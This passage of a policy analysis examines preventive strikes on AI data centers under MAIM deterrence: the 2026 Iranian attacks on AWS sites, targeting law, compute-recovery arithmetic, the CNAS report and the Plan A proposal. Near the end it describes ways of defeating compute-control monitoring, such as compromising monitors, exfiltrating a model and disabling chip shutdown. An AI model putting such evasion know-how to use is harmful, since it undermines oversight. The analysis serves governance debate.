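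The Chinese officials may have intended that. The United States might hesitate to send its navy to defend Taiwan if it expected blackouts at home as a result. The access could also have a more practical use, because ports, railways and power stations on Guam and the American west coast would help move forces toward Taiwan. Or the diplomats may have been improvising an explanation for a decision made by the hackers' superiors.

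Green and Long's reasoning implies that China should have kept the intrusions secret, which it apparently tried to do. The American government discovered them and could have watched quietly to learn more, but it published the hackers' methods so that companies could look for intrusions. This let network owners remove some of the hackers' access, but it also showed the hackers what to change. Once the intrusions were public, the Chinese officials had less to lose by hinting at their purpose. Access that network owners can remove is a poor threat unless they doubt that they have found all of it. In January 2024 the head of the American cybersecurity agency told Congress that the known intrusions were probably only a small part of the total.

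## What standing preparation against AI data centers would require

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that holds thousands of specialised chips and their power and cooling equipment. Developers use the chips' capacity, known as compute, to train and run AI systems. They train their largest models on training clusters, which are large groups of linked chips, usually at one site. These sites are expensive and cannot be moved, so the MAIM thesis includes kinetic strikes (attacks by physical force) among the ways to sabotage a rival's AI project.

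No government has acknowledged a standing plan for a preventive strike on AI data centers, so there is no direct case to study. The closest case is a series of Iranian attacks on commercial data centers in 2026, which were retaliatory rather than preventive. The rest of the evidence comes from published estimates of where the world's compute is, how fast it grows and how much of it an attacker would have to destroy.

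### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby explosion damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts work for the US military there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS declined to comment on that claim. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a downed drone, so Iran may have missed its target.

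AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so the others can keep running if one fails. The UAE region lost two of its three zones on the first day, and the Bahrain region lost one. Amazon reported structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from firefighting. Several large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions.

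Chan (2026) noted in *Iran’s revenge* that the outages stayed local, unlike past AWS software failures that had spread around the world. But Amazon warned customers at the outset that the physical damage would make recovery slow. On 3 March it said work in the UAE was progressing. After Iran struck again in March and early April, Amazon said restoring normal operations in the UAE would take "several months", according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

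On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had moved their work to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS could not recover data that existed only in the lost zones.

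Iran also widened its threats. On 11 March a semi-official Iranian news agency listed dozens of technology facilities in the region as suitable targets. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, reports that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes, and that Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets. Iran threatened a $30 billion data center in the UAE that is part of Stargate, a group of very large AI projects led by OpenAI, but did not carry out that threat.

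### The limits of the Gulf case

The attacks are good evidence that cheap weapons can put a large data center out of service for more than half a year. But nearly everything else about the situation favoured the attacker, so the attacks are only weak evidence about a preventive strike on a rival's AI project.

Iran was already under heavy bombardment, so it had much less to lose by hitting commercial buildings than a state that would start a war by doing so. The UAE and Bahrain are also close enough for Iran to reach with drones. The sites were lightly protected. AWS data centers have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which, as Chan pointed out, cannot stop a missile. Nearby air defences also had to cover military bases, cities and oil facilities.

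Iran also did not need to choose its targets carefully, because damage to almost any well-known American company would have made the war harder on the United States and its partners. The sites it damaged were general cloud sites that served banks and delivery companies, and there is no public sign that the damage delayed the training of any leading AI model. An attacker trying to stop a specific AI project would have to find the sites that project was using.

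Iran struck the Gulf data centers about a day after the war began, but that timing reveals little about how much it had prepared. Nobody has published the time of the order or said whether Iran had studied the sites beforehand. Large data centers are hard to hide, so Iran could presumably have chosen them at short notice. The attacks probably resemble the version of the imaginary strike in which the leader settles for an easier target that needs no long study.

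The damage also accumulated over several attacks. In Bahrain most customers had time to leave after the March strikes, and the region became unavailable only when a second zone failed in April. A state that hoped to end a rival's project in one night could not count on being able to strike again a month later.

### The legal dispute over dual-use sites

The law on how to fight a war is separate from the law on whether a state may start one. Most debate since March 2026 has been about the law on how to fight, because Iran attacked during a war.

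Under international humanitarian law, attackers must presume a building is civilian. It becomes a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and damaging it "offers a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, applied this test to "dual-use" data centers, which serve both soldiers and civilians. It concluded that such a site may be a lawful target, but found no public information on whether the Amazon sites were supporting military operations.

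Lawyers disagree more about how to apply the test for a lawful target than about the test itself. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told the American news site The Intercept that a data center used only or mainly for military work is a lawful target. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague said that when a site shared by military and civilian users makes an effective military contribution, the whole building is a military objective under the dominant view.

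An attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, writing for the law website Just Security, argued that an attacker must limit the destruction to the area with the military servers if it can. But the attacker may not know where those servers are. Castellanos-Jankiewicz said that cloud systems are often opaque even to the companies that run them, and that this makes the attacker's legal duties considerably harder to meet.

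In UNIDIR's view, the military advantage of destroying a site does not depend on whether the enemy has a backup. This prevents a state from making its military computers immune simply by duplicating them. But if the work moves to another zone within seconds, it is hard to see what definite advantage the attacker has gained, while civilians may have lost bank or hospital records stored there.

A preventive strike would be harder to justify than Iran's attack, because the model the attacker fears would not exist yet. The Intercept asked whether a data center that had helped train Claude, which American forces reportedly used in the 2026 campaign, was now equivalent to a bomb factory. Kalpouzos replied that the facts at the time of the attack matter, not past use. A site currently training a model for military operations, for example to classify objects better, could be a lawful target.

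An attacker might still rely on the word "purpose", which lawyers generally read as the enemy's intended future use of an object. The attacker would then need evidence that the rival meant to use the coming model in war. There would be little such evidence if a company were training a general-purpose model for paying customers, and more if a government were building one for its armed forces.

If there were no war, the attacker would also have to justify using force at all. The UN panel that endorsed self-defence against a "truly imminent" attack did not extend it to a rival's future capability. The data center also might not be in the rival's territory. UNIDIR warned that military cloud networks can run through neutral countries, so shutting one down might mean bombing a country that was not involved.

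Lawyers reviewing targets need recent evidence of what each site does and for whom. A lawyer could approve a target in January and have to review it again in June because the operator had taken on a different customer.

### Visible sites and the hidden training run

Nuclear plants and AI data centers seem similar as targets because both are large, costly and fixed in place. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have built a model of AI as an instrument of national power, according to Help Net Security. It treats chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as resources that a rival can try to degrade. But the model is qualitative, so it cannot show how much damage would be enough.

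Outsiders can find many of the largest sites. In September 2026 *AI data centers*, the best-known public database, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. It didn't cover the rest, even though builders had little reason to hide their sites at the time. Intelligence agencies presumably know more.

Planners can know where a data center is without knowing what its chips are doing. An enrichment plant has one function, whereas the same AI chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or choose advertisements. The five developers with the most resources together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta, for example, used much of its compute to decide what people see on its social networks.

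A data center can also change users without any visible construction. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center from its competitor xAI. A target file listing xAI as the user would have been out of date once Anthropic moved in, though the site would have looked the same in satellite photographs. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, as Google said it had done for its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. And there may be no single decisive run, since much progress comes from thousands of smaller experiments.

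Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 40 large sites and that one of them hosts the decisive training run. An attacker can strike ten and has a 90 percent chance of success at each. If it chooses the ten at random, its chance of stopping the run is

0.9 × 10/40 ≈ 23 percent.

With a reliable source inside the project, an attacker could strike one site with a 90 percent chance of success. A better source would help much more than additional bombers. At Son Tay, the raiders reached the camp after the prisoners had already left. At al-Kibar, photographs from inside the building identified the target, as a source would have to do here, but the Syrian reactor, unlike an AI project, could not move to another building over a weekend.

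Destroying the right cluster might also leave the model intact. A trained model is a set of numbers that its developer can copy, and developers save copies during training so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. In the Gulf, AWS customers with copies elsewhere resumed work, while those without them lost their data. Iran could have moved its enriched uranium out of Fordow by truck before the bombs fell, but a developer can send a model elsewhere much faster and keep the original.

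### Munitions, bunkers and defended airspace

Most AI data centers are ordinary buildings above ground, and the Gulf attacks confirmed that ordinary weapons can damage them badly, so an attacker would not need a purpose-built weapon such as the GBU-57. UNIDIR described the largest data centers as the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely costly to protect. Their size also helps the defender, because a single hit may leave most of a campus working.

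Data centers may not stay this vulnerable. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI project and considering dispersed sites and underground or blast-resistant buildings. If other countries do the same, target development will become slower and more like the study of Fordow, in which American analysts gathered some of their most useful evidence while Iran was still digging. A state that wanted the option of striking a buried training cluster would have to start watching when construction began. Building underground would also slow the defender, who would have to spend money and time on tunnels instead of chips.

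Distance and defences would protect data centers in the United States and China more than reinforced buildings would. The Modern War Institute observed that most of the two countries' data centers will be inside their own borders, which gives some protection "from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". In June 2025 the United States used about 125 aircraft to strike three sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons and whose air defences Israel had already been attacking for more than a week. An attack on dozens of sites deep inside a nuclear power would need many times the force and would meet intact defences.

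To preserve surprise, the attacker would have to hit the sites at nearly the same time. Otherwise, the operators of the surviving sites would copy their work elsewhere and disperse what they could. Coordination on that scale needs rehearsal. Even capturing Nicolás Maduro at a single compound took more than 150 aircraft and repeated practice.

The attacker would also need to survive retaliation. Before attacking Iran in February 2026, the United States spent weeks moving defences into the region. No comparable build-up would reliably protect a country from the nuclear missiles of Russia, China or the United States. Preparation could make such a strike quicker to carry out, but a leader would still hesitate to order it, mainly for fear of nuclear retaliation.

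### How fast the target list goes out of date

Most of what American analysts learned about Fordow stayed true for years because the facility stayed in the same place. The list of important AI sites changes much faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several companies have had the largest one during that time.

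The growth of compute gives a rough idea of how quickly a target list ages. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, as Epoch AI estimated in October 2026. If the installed stock grows at the same rate, the compute that existed a year ago makes up only

1 / 2.5 = 40 percent

of what exists today, and the compute of two years ago makes up 16 percent. So a complete target list that nobody has updated for a year could miss up to 60 percent of the compute. The real figure would be lower, because operators put many of their new chips into sites that analysts already know.

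Keeping the list current takes people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 40 sites needs 60 days of study and that a military has five teams of analysts. They would need

40 / 5 × 60 = 480 days

to finish. In 480 days compute would grow more than threefold, so the first files would be badly out of date before the teams completed the last one. Ten teams could do the work in 240 days, but the attacker would then have twice as many specialists watching data centers instead of missile bases. Software that compares new satellite images with old ones might speed up the search for new buildings. It would help much less with learning who was renting them.

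Strikes based on wrong or outdated records can also kill people who have nothing to do with the war, as reportedly happened in Belgrade and Minab. Such errors become more likely when a target list has dozens of commercial sites that change every few months.

### How quickly destroyed compute comes back

Planners of strikes on nuclear programmes ask how long the enemy would need to rebuild. For AI data centers, that depends on whether the factories that make the chips are still working. If they are, a country can recover quickly, because the chips it installs in the few months after a strike will roughly match the computing power of all those it installed before.

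Let S be a country's installed compute at the moment of the attack, and let T be the time in which installed compute doubles. Without an attack, the stock after t months would be S × 2^(t/T), so the country adds S × (2^(t/T) − 1) during that time. Now suppose that an attack destroys a share f of the stock and that new chips keep arriving on the old schedule. After t months the country has

(1 − f) × S + S × (2^(t/T) − 1) = S × (2^(t/T) − f).

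It has regained its old level when this equals S, which means that 2^(t/T) = 1 + f. The recovery time is therefore

t = T × log₂(1 + f).

If compute doubles every seven months and the attack destroys 90 percent of it, recovery takes 7 × log₂(1.9) months, or about 6.5.

Nine months is a better figure for the doubling time than seven for now. The seven-month figure comes from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which found that compute had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The October 2026 estimate starts in 2024, after the surge that followed the release of ChatGPT, and gives a doubling time of nine months. Both estimates measure quarterly chip sales rather than the installed stock, but sales and stock would grow at the same rate if growth were steady. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times over the past year, which implies a doubling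 time of a little under nine months.

| Share destroyed | Recovery if compute doubles every 7 months | Recovery if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 75 percent | 5.7 months | 7.3 months |
| 90 percent | 6.5 months | 8.3 months |
| 100 percent | 7 months | 9 months |

Even an attack that destroyed everything would set the defender back by only one doubling time. Raising the share destroyed from 50 to 90 percent would add three months to the delay, but might require hitting many more sites.

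Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 allow a rough check of the formula. By then, companies had sold chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common unit of AI compute. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running and four million were waiting to be installed. An attack that disabled 90 percent of the running chips would leave 1.6 million. Installing the waiting chips would raise that to 5.6 million within three months, or 35 percent of the level before the attack. With a doubling time of nine months, the formula gives 36 percent.

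These are global figures, and one country's compute may grow faster or slower. The formula also assumes that there are buildings and enough electricity for the new chips. Recovery would take longer if an attack wrecked the halls meant for them or scared investors away from building more. In the Gulf, AWS had not restored its Bahrain region after six months, even though chips were on sale throughout.

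Regaining the old level also differs from catching up with the old schedule. Suppose that a project needs four times the compute the country has today. With a nine-month doubling time it would get there in 18 months. After an attack that destroyed 90 percent, it would get there in

9 × log₂(4 + 0.9) ≈ 20.6 months,

a delay of only about two and a half months. The further ahead the goal, the less a single attack matters, because most of the compute the project will use does not exist yet.

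Longer delays require an attacker to stop the replacements. If it destroyed 90 percent of the stock and then 90 percent of all new compute as it arrived, the country would need

9 × log₂(10) ≈ 30 months

to regain its old level. If it shut down chip production instead, the delay would be the time needed to restart the factories plus the recovery time. Two years to restart them, for example, would bring the total to about 32 months, provided that production resumed at its old pace. But destroying new compute for two and a half years means fighting a long war. Years of preparation for a fast opening strike would not supply the weapons, or the political support, to continue it.

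### The strike-delay model

A model published in 2026 covers these possibilities in more detail for the United States and China. Its author argued online that nobody knew how practical it was for states to sabotage each other's AI projects, so nobody could predict whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone.

The model first sets a target for the compute needed to reach a milestone such as superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It measures "effective" compute, which also counts better methods, so a method that halves the computation needed for the same result doubles effective compute. It then projects how much compute each country will have, using published forecasts and Epoch AI's data. In this projection, China's share of the world total falls from about 14 percent at the start to 9 percent by the time of the strike because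 of tighter export controls.

The next step is a model of software progress, in which more compute speeds up the search for better methods. Each simulated strike removes some compute, and the delay is how much later the milestone is reached than it would be without the strike. The simulations differ in the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also strikes the chip supply chain, whether the attacks continue, and whether the defender pools its remaining chips.

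Strikes on the largest data centers alone caused little delay, even when they destroyed 90 percent of a country's compute, for the reason given by the recovery formula. Attacks on the chip supply chain produced a peak delay almost ten times as long, but they worked best early, before most of the necessary chips had been made and installed. Combining the two kept the attack useful for longer, and continuously destroying new compute was the most effective option.

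In the model, strikes during the last year before superintelligence delayed it by no more than three years. By then AI systems would be speeding up research, so better methods could make up for missing chips. The author estimated that kinetic strikes overall would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and warned against relying on them for an indefinite stalemate.

Even a delay of that size would require hitting several dozen targets, counting both data centers and the supply chain, an estimate the author called conservative. The number of separate hits would be higher, because the estimate counts sites rather than weapons. China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, with armed forces less able to reach the other side's territory, and it would damage the supply of chips that its own developers use. The author judged such a strike almost infeasible.

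The three-year limit is uncertain. It depends on AI rapidly accelerating AI research, and a slower acceleration would give the attacker a longer delay. The model also assumes that the defender spends whatever it takes to keep building, whereas the author expected attacks to frighten private investors and insurers. However, the delay could be shorter than modeled, because the model assumes a success rate for the attacker's bombers and missiles that no military has demonstrated against a nuclear power.

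### Pooling the surviving chips

After an attack, a government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading developer. In the model, that developer gets nine-tenths of the remaining compute and of all compute built later, and uses it only for AI research. This almost cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and the supply chain. After weaker strikes on the supply chain, it sometimes leaves the developer with more compute for research than it would have had without an attack.

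The result is less strange than it looks, because leading developers use only part of their country's chips. Suppose that a country has 100 units of compute and that its leading developer has 20. In the model, serving customers initially takes 37 percent of the leader's compute, which leaves 12.6 units for research. An attack then destroys 80 percent of everything, evenly spread. Pooling nine-tenths of what is left gives the leader

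0.9 × 20 = 18 units

for research, more than it had before. The attack would have to destroy about 86 percent of the country's compute before pooling stopped making up for the loss.

Attackers who knew where the leading developer worked would concentrate the damage there rather than spread it evenly. But if they destroyed only the leader's 20 units, 80 would remain elsewhere, and pooling would give the leader 72. To hold the leader back, an attacker would therefore also have to destroy the compute of companies that do no advanced AI research. That makes the target list longer, and the legal case for each added target is weaker.

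Pooling would probably work less smoothly than these sums imply. The surviving chips would belong to different companies, have different designs and sit in smaller clusters far apart, so they would be worse for one large training run than the cluster they replaced. Moving customers off them would interrupt other businesses, and the owners might go to court. A government that had already prepared the legal powers and technical plans could pool the chips faster. Standing plans can speed up defenders as well as attackers, and defenders' plans carry much less risk of starting a war.

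### The best time to strike comes too early

In the model, an attack does the most damage when compute is scarce, the chip supply chain still matters and there are few targets. But that is also when there is the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous. By the time powerful systems exist and a leader can see the threat, most of the necessary chips have been installed. Israel faced a milder version of this problem at al-Kibar, where it had a deadline but already knew what the building was.

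A ready force could help only slightly with this problem. If an attack took six months to prepare after the order, compute would grow by more than half in the meantime, and the target list would grow with it. Preparing in advance could remove that delay, but it would not help the leader judge how close a rival was to superintelligence. An attack ordered years too soon would be an act of war against a project that might never have succeeded.

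## What preparation against data centers would signal

Israel hid its drones in Iran until the night it used them. A state preparing to attack a rival's AI data centers might instead let the rival see its preparations, hoping the rival would stop the project without being attacked. Deterrence by Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if rivals know about the threat of sabotage.

### What MAIM's authors proposed

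Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in March 2025. They reasoned that a state building superintelligence endangers every other state, because it may be able to dominate them if it succeeds, and the damage may spread beyond its borders if it loses control of the system. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it finishes. The three argue that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers, whether or not any government has adopted it as policy.

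Their list of methods begins with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. It continues with open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants and ends with missiles or bombs, which they thought states would probably not need. They wanted governments to make this sequence, known as an escalation ladder, clear in advance. A rival that knows the ladder can predict what will follow if it continues, and is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on one cooling system for the start of a general war.

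"Superintelligence Strategy" also advises building large data centers far from cities, as nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos. A leader will more readily order an attack that kills dozens of technicians than one that kills thousands of residents, so remote sites make the threat of attack more believable but also make an unnecessary attack more likely.

Transparency would protect harmless projects. Most data centers serve ordinary customers, and the paper argues that states should be able to distinguish these from a bid for dominance. It suggests inspections, possibly by AI systems that would answer simple questions about a site without revealing its secrets. But an inspector who learned which building held the main training cluster, who used it and where its power came in would have much of the information an attacker needs to plan a strike. A state that fears an attack will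 therefore want inspectors to learn as little as possible.

### The case for preparing openly

The online essay *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* sets out the reasoning from MAIM to open preparation. If no country can build superintelligence alone without rivals sabotaging it, development has to proceed on terms that the main powers at least tacitly accept. It would be slower than an unrestrained race, leaving more time for technical safety work, and no single country or company would dominate. If sabotage is both inevitable and stabilising, governments should become good at it by building the institutions, publishing an escalation ladder and drafting contingency plans. The essay adds that all of this depends on a credible threat of sabotage.

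A short execution time is another reason to prepare, since it lets a leader wait for better evidence about the rival's project before deciding whether to strike. But the rival sees the same squadrons and target lists whether the leader wants to wait or has already decided, so it may take precautions that bring the crisis closer.

### Red lines and credibility

In 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, argued that MAIM as proposed would struggle to deter anyone. A deterrent threat needs a red line, a specific act that will trigger the response. The main concern in the MAIM proposal was AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help, because progress could then accelerate sharply. But outsiders may not see this happening inside a company, or may see it too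 late to act. MIRI's team wanted clearer red lines, set at an earlier stage of AI development.

Some arithmetic shows why an unclear line weakens a threat. Suppose that pressing ahead with a forbidden project is worth 40 to a state and that a strike would cost it 100. Its rival would strike 70 percent of the time if the state crossed the line and, by mistake, 10 percent of the time if it did not. Crossing the line then adds

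(0.7 − 0.1) × 100 = 60

to the state's expected loss, which is more than the 40 it would gain, so it holds back. Now suppose that the line is so vague that the rival would strike an innocent project 40 percent of the time. Crossing adds only 30, and the state presses ahead, although the threat is as strong as before.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that vague threats have deterred states before. NATO never told the Soviet Union exactly which attack in Europe would bring a nuclear response. But a Soviet tank crossing into West Germany would have been unmistakable, and a company's research computers give no such clear signal.

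The forecaster Peter Wildeford made a similar point in 2025 when he compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, whereas AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden. Nuclear retaliation would certainly devastate the attacker, while sabotage might only delay a project. MAIM also requires a state to attack first, because of what a rival is building, instead of retaliating for an attack. A leader might be unwilling to start a war over a training run, even if that leader would certainly retaliate for the destruction of a city.

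Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, reviewed the debate in 2025 by separating the premises that MAIM needs. For it to restrain the United States, China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, it must be willing to sabotage the project, and the United States must back down instead of retaliating or hardening its sites. People who study the question dispute all three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances are 70, 50 and 60 percent, each given the ones before. The chance that the whole argument holds is

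0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21 percent.

If the figure is low, a state could prepare for years without changing its rival's plans. MAIM would still have some use, because even a one-in-five chance of losing a huge investment might make a government more cautious.

### The CNAS report

How China would react to open American preparation is unknown, but a small episode in 2026 gives some clues. It began on 27 August, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama White House. Stokes assumed, rather than predicted, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks, was imminent or already existed. He then considered what would follow for American and Chinese power.

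The report makes nine recommendations, and none of them is to bomb anything. They include tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and opening diplomatic channels with allies and with China. The fifth is a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might try to keep China from building AGI. The sixth is to prepare to copy or steal the technology in case China succeeds first.

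The body of the report goes further than the list. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and that kinetic attacks would "carry the most escalation risk". He still wanted the government to consider attacks on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before the system existed, and thought this might become necessary if China made a surprise breakthrough. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the danger of a general war.

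At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

He therefore proposed studying strikes, not launching them. But deciding what evidence would justify an attack and which weapons suit which buildings is the first step in a standing contingency plan. In the American system, the result might resemble a commander's estimate, the least detailed kind of plan. Even an accurate summary of his proposal would give a Chinese officer reason to pay attention.

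A scenario exercise is the mildest part of the proposal, and it has a precedent. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants faced an imaginary AGI crisis and worked out what it meant for the United States, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. Such a game requires no movement of forces. A Pentagon exercise that included target analysts and bomber planners would be much closer to real preparation, and a rival that learned of it would probably recognize the difference.

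The idea of bombing data centers was also circulating before Stokes wrote. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, said he heard it in war colleges, military journals and Silicon Valley. He called it irresponsible and said it was "taking hold in capitals around the world".

### From a recommendation to a headline

TechRadar's headline presented the study as an instruction to bomb Chinese data centers, and its article said the report suggests AGI is inevitable, a claim Stokes had avoided. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. Its summary is labelled AI-generated, and a notice says the contents should not be treated as the organisation's official views. The title is still wrong, and a later researcher may find this public entry before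 the original study.

Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, published its version quickly, at 7:41 on the morning of 4 September, when it was still Thursday evening in Washington. Its headline said that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centers and called this "extremely reckless". The phrase seems to come from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who had said that striking data centers over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness".

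Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, had responded by the same day. It called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It also pointed to CNAS's links with the government through Kurt Campbell, a co-founder who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It warned that the think tank's extreme ideas could become policy, and ended by calling for open international cooperation on AI.

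Global Times also misused a quotation. It reported Stokes's phrase about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted policy impact from the start. In the fuller quotation, he was describing how an earlier generation of policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons. The article also used the term "preemptive strike," but an attack on a system that does not exist yet would be preventive.

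### What state media can reveal about Beijing

The reaction shows that China's state media found it useful to cast China as the defender of civilian infrastructure and the United States as afraid of fair competition. It also shows that a think tank's ties to former officials can make its ideas look like government trial balloons, even if nobody in government asked for them.

Global Times's denunciation of the report reveals little about what China's leaders believe, because the newspaper would probably have published it whether they were alarmed, amused or unaware of the report. Moving a data center underground would be far better evidence of fear, because it costs billions, while an angry article costs very little.

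State media and the government do not always react alike. After American bombers attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Chinese state media voiced fears that China's own underground nuclear sites were vulnerable to similar attacks, while Beijing's response was fairly muted, according to a US Air Force think tank report that The Washington Times (2026) described. These reactions are more informative than the reaction to Stokes because they followed an actual strike, but they do not show what the Chinese military did about its tunnels.

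The CNAS episode did not visibly disturb diplomacy either. On 25 September, three weeks after the Global Times article, the American government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. A think tank report was perhaps too minor to affect talks between presidents. The talks might have gone differently if the Pentagon had built a copy of a Chinese data center in Nevada.

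### Mutually assured compute destruction

MAIM assumes that data centers are already vulnerable. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China agree to keep them vulnerable. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the deal but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

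*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, lists the plan's four principles. Governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI software, each improvement speeds up the next, and capabilities rise very fast. They would also make research at frontier training sites public and let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities. Finally, they would keep progress reversible, so that they could destroy the compute built under the deal if it failed.

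Because neither government trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them. They would then locate every existing chip and move all chips into secure data centers that both can audit.

Under an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centers would be in Canada and would depend on messages from the United States. If either side broke the deal, the other could bomb its data centers and stop sending the messages.

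Under MAIM, Chinese missiles aimed at American data centers might look like the start of a war. Under Plan A, both governments would have agreed to the missiles, and an American air defence battery arriving in Mongolia would be the suspicious act. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union both stayed vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew because it wanted better defences.

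### Forethought's criticism

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the deal could make its own failure much worse. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, broadly sympathises with the plan. Its concern is that software progress stops around 2030 while compute keeps growing, by about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two such rises by 2033 give

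5 × 5 = 25 times,

and four by 2040 give about 600 times. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about 15 days in 2033 and about 15 hours in 2040.

Those hours would have to cover detection, decision and destruction. In June 2025 American bombers needed 25 to 31 hours after the president's go-ahead to hit Iran, so a force that slow would arrive too late in 2040. Missiles in northern China could reach Mongolia within minutes, and stopping the encrypted messages might be quicker still. With weapons that close, almost all of the response time would be spent noticing the violation and deciding what to do.

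Forethought doubts that either step would be fast enough. A cheating government could compromise the monitoring equipment, perhaps by having millions of AI systems search for weaknesses. It could copy its model out of the data centers just before losing them, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. It could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism on its chips and fly in troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests barring each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centers and training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for flaws in the monitoring.

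A third power would complicate the deal. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States then couldn't disable all of Europe's compute without China's help, and China and Europe might cheat together.

Forethought worries most about whether leaders would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, which is what everyone wants. In Plan A, the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centers after the United States had cheated, but the plan needs China to be willing to do so.

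The choice facing the cheated government can be put in numbers. Let L be the harm it would suffer from a runaway intelligence explosion, and C the cost of carrying out the destruction on both sides. It should act only if

(chance of disaster if it waits − chance if it acts) × L > C.

If acting lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent, the government should act when L is more than 2.5 times C. If a more sceptical leader thinks the chance is only 30 percent without action, and that acting would still lower it to 20 percent, L has to be more than ten times C. A change of government could therefore undo the deterrent even if the missiles stayed the same.

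And C would be enormous. Destroying the data centers would not be enough, because chip factories could soon replace them, and by the late 2030s robots could quickly rebuild the factories. The other side would have to be able to strike the factories and robots too. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. It notes that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its products. Forethought expects far greater pressure against bombing whole industries.

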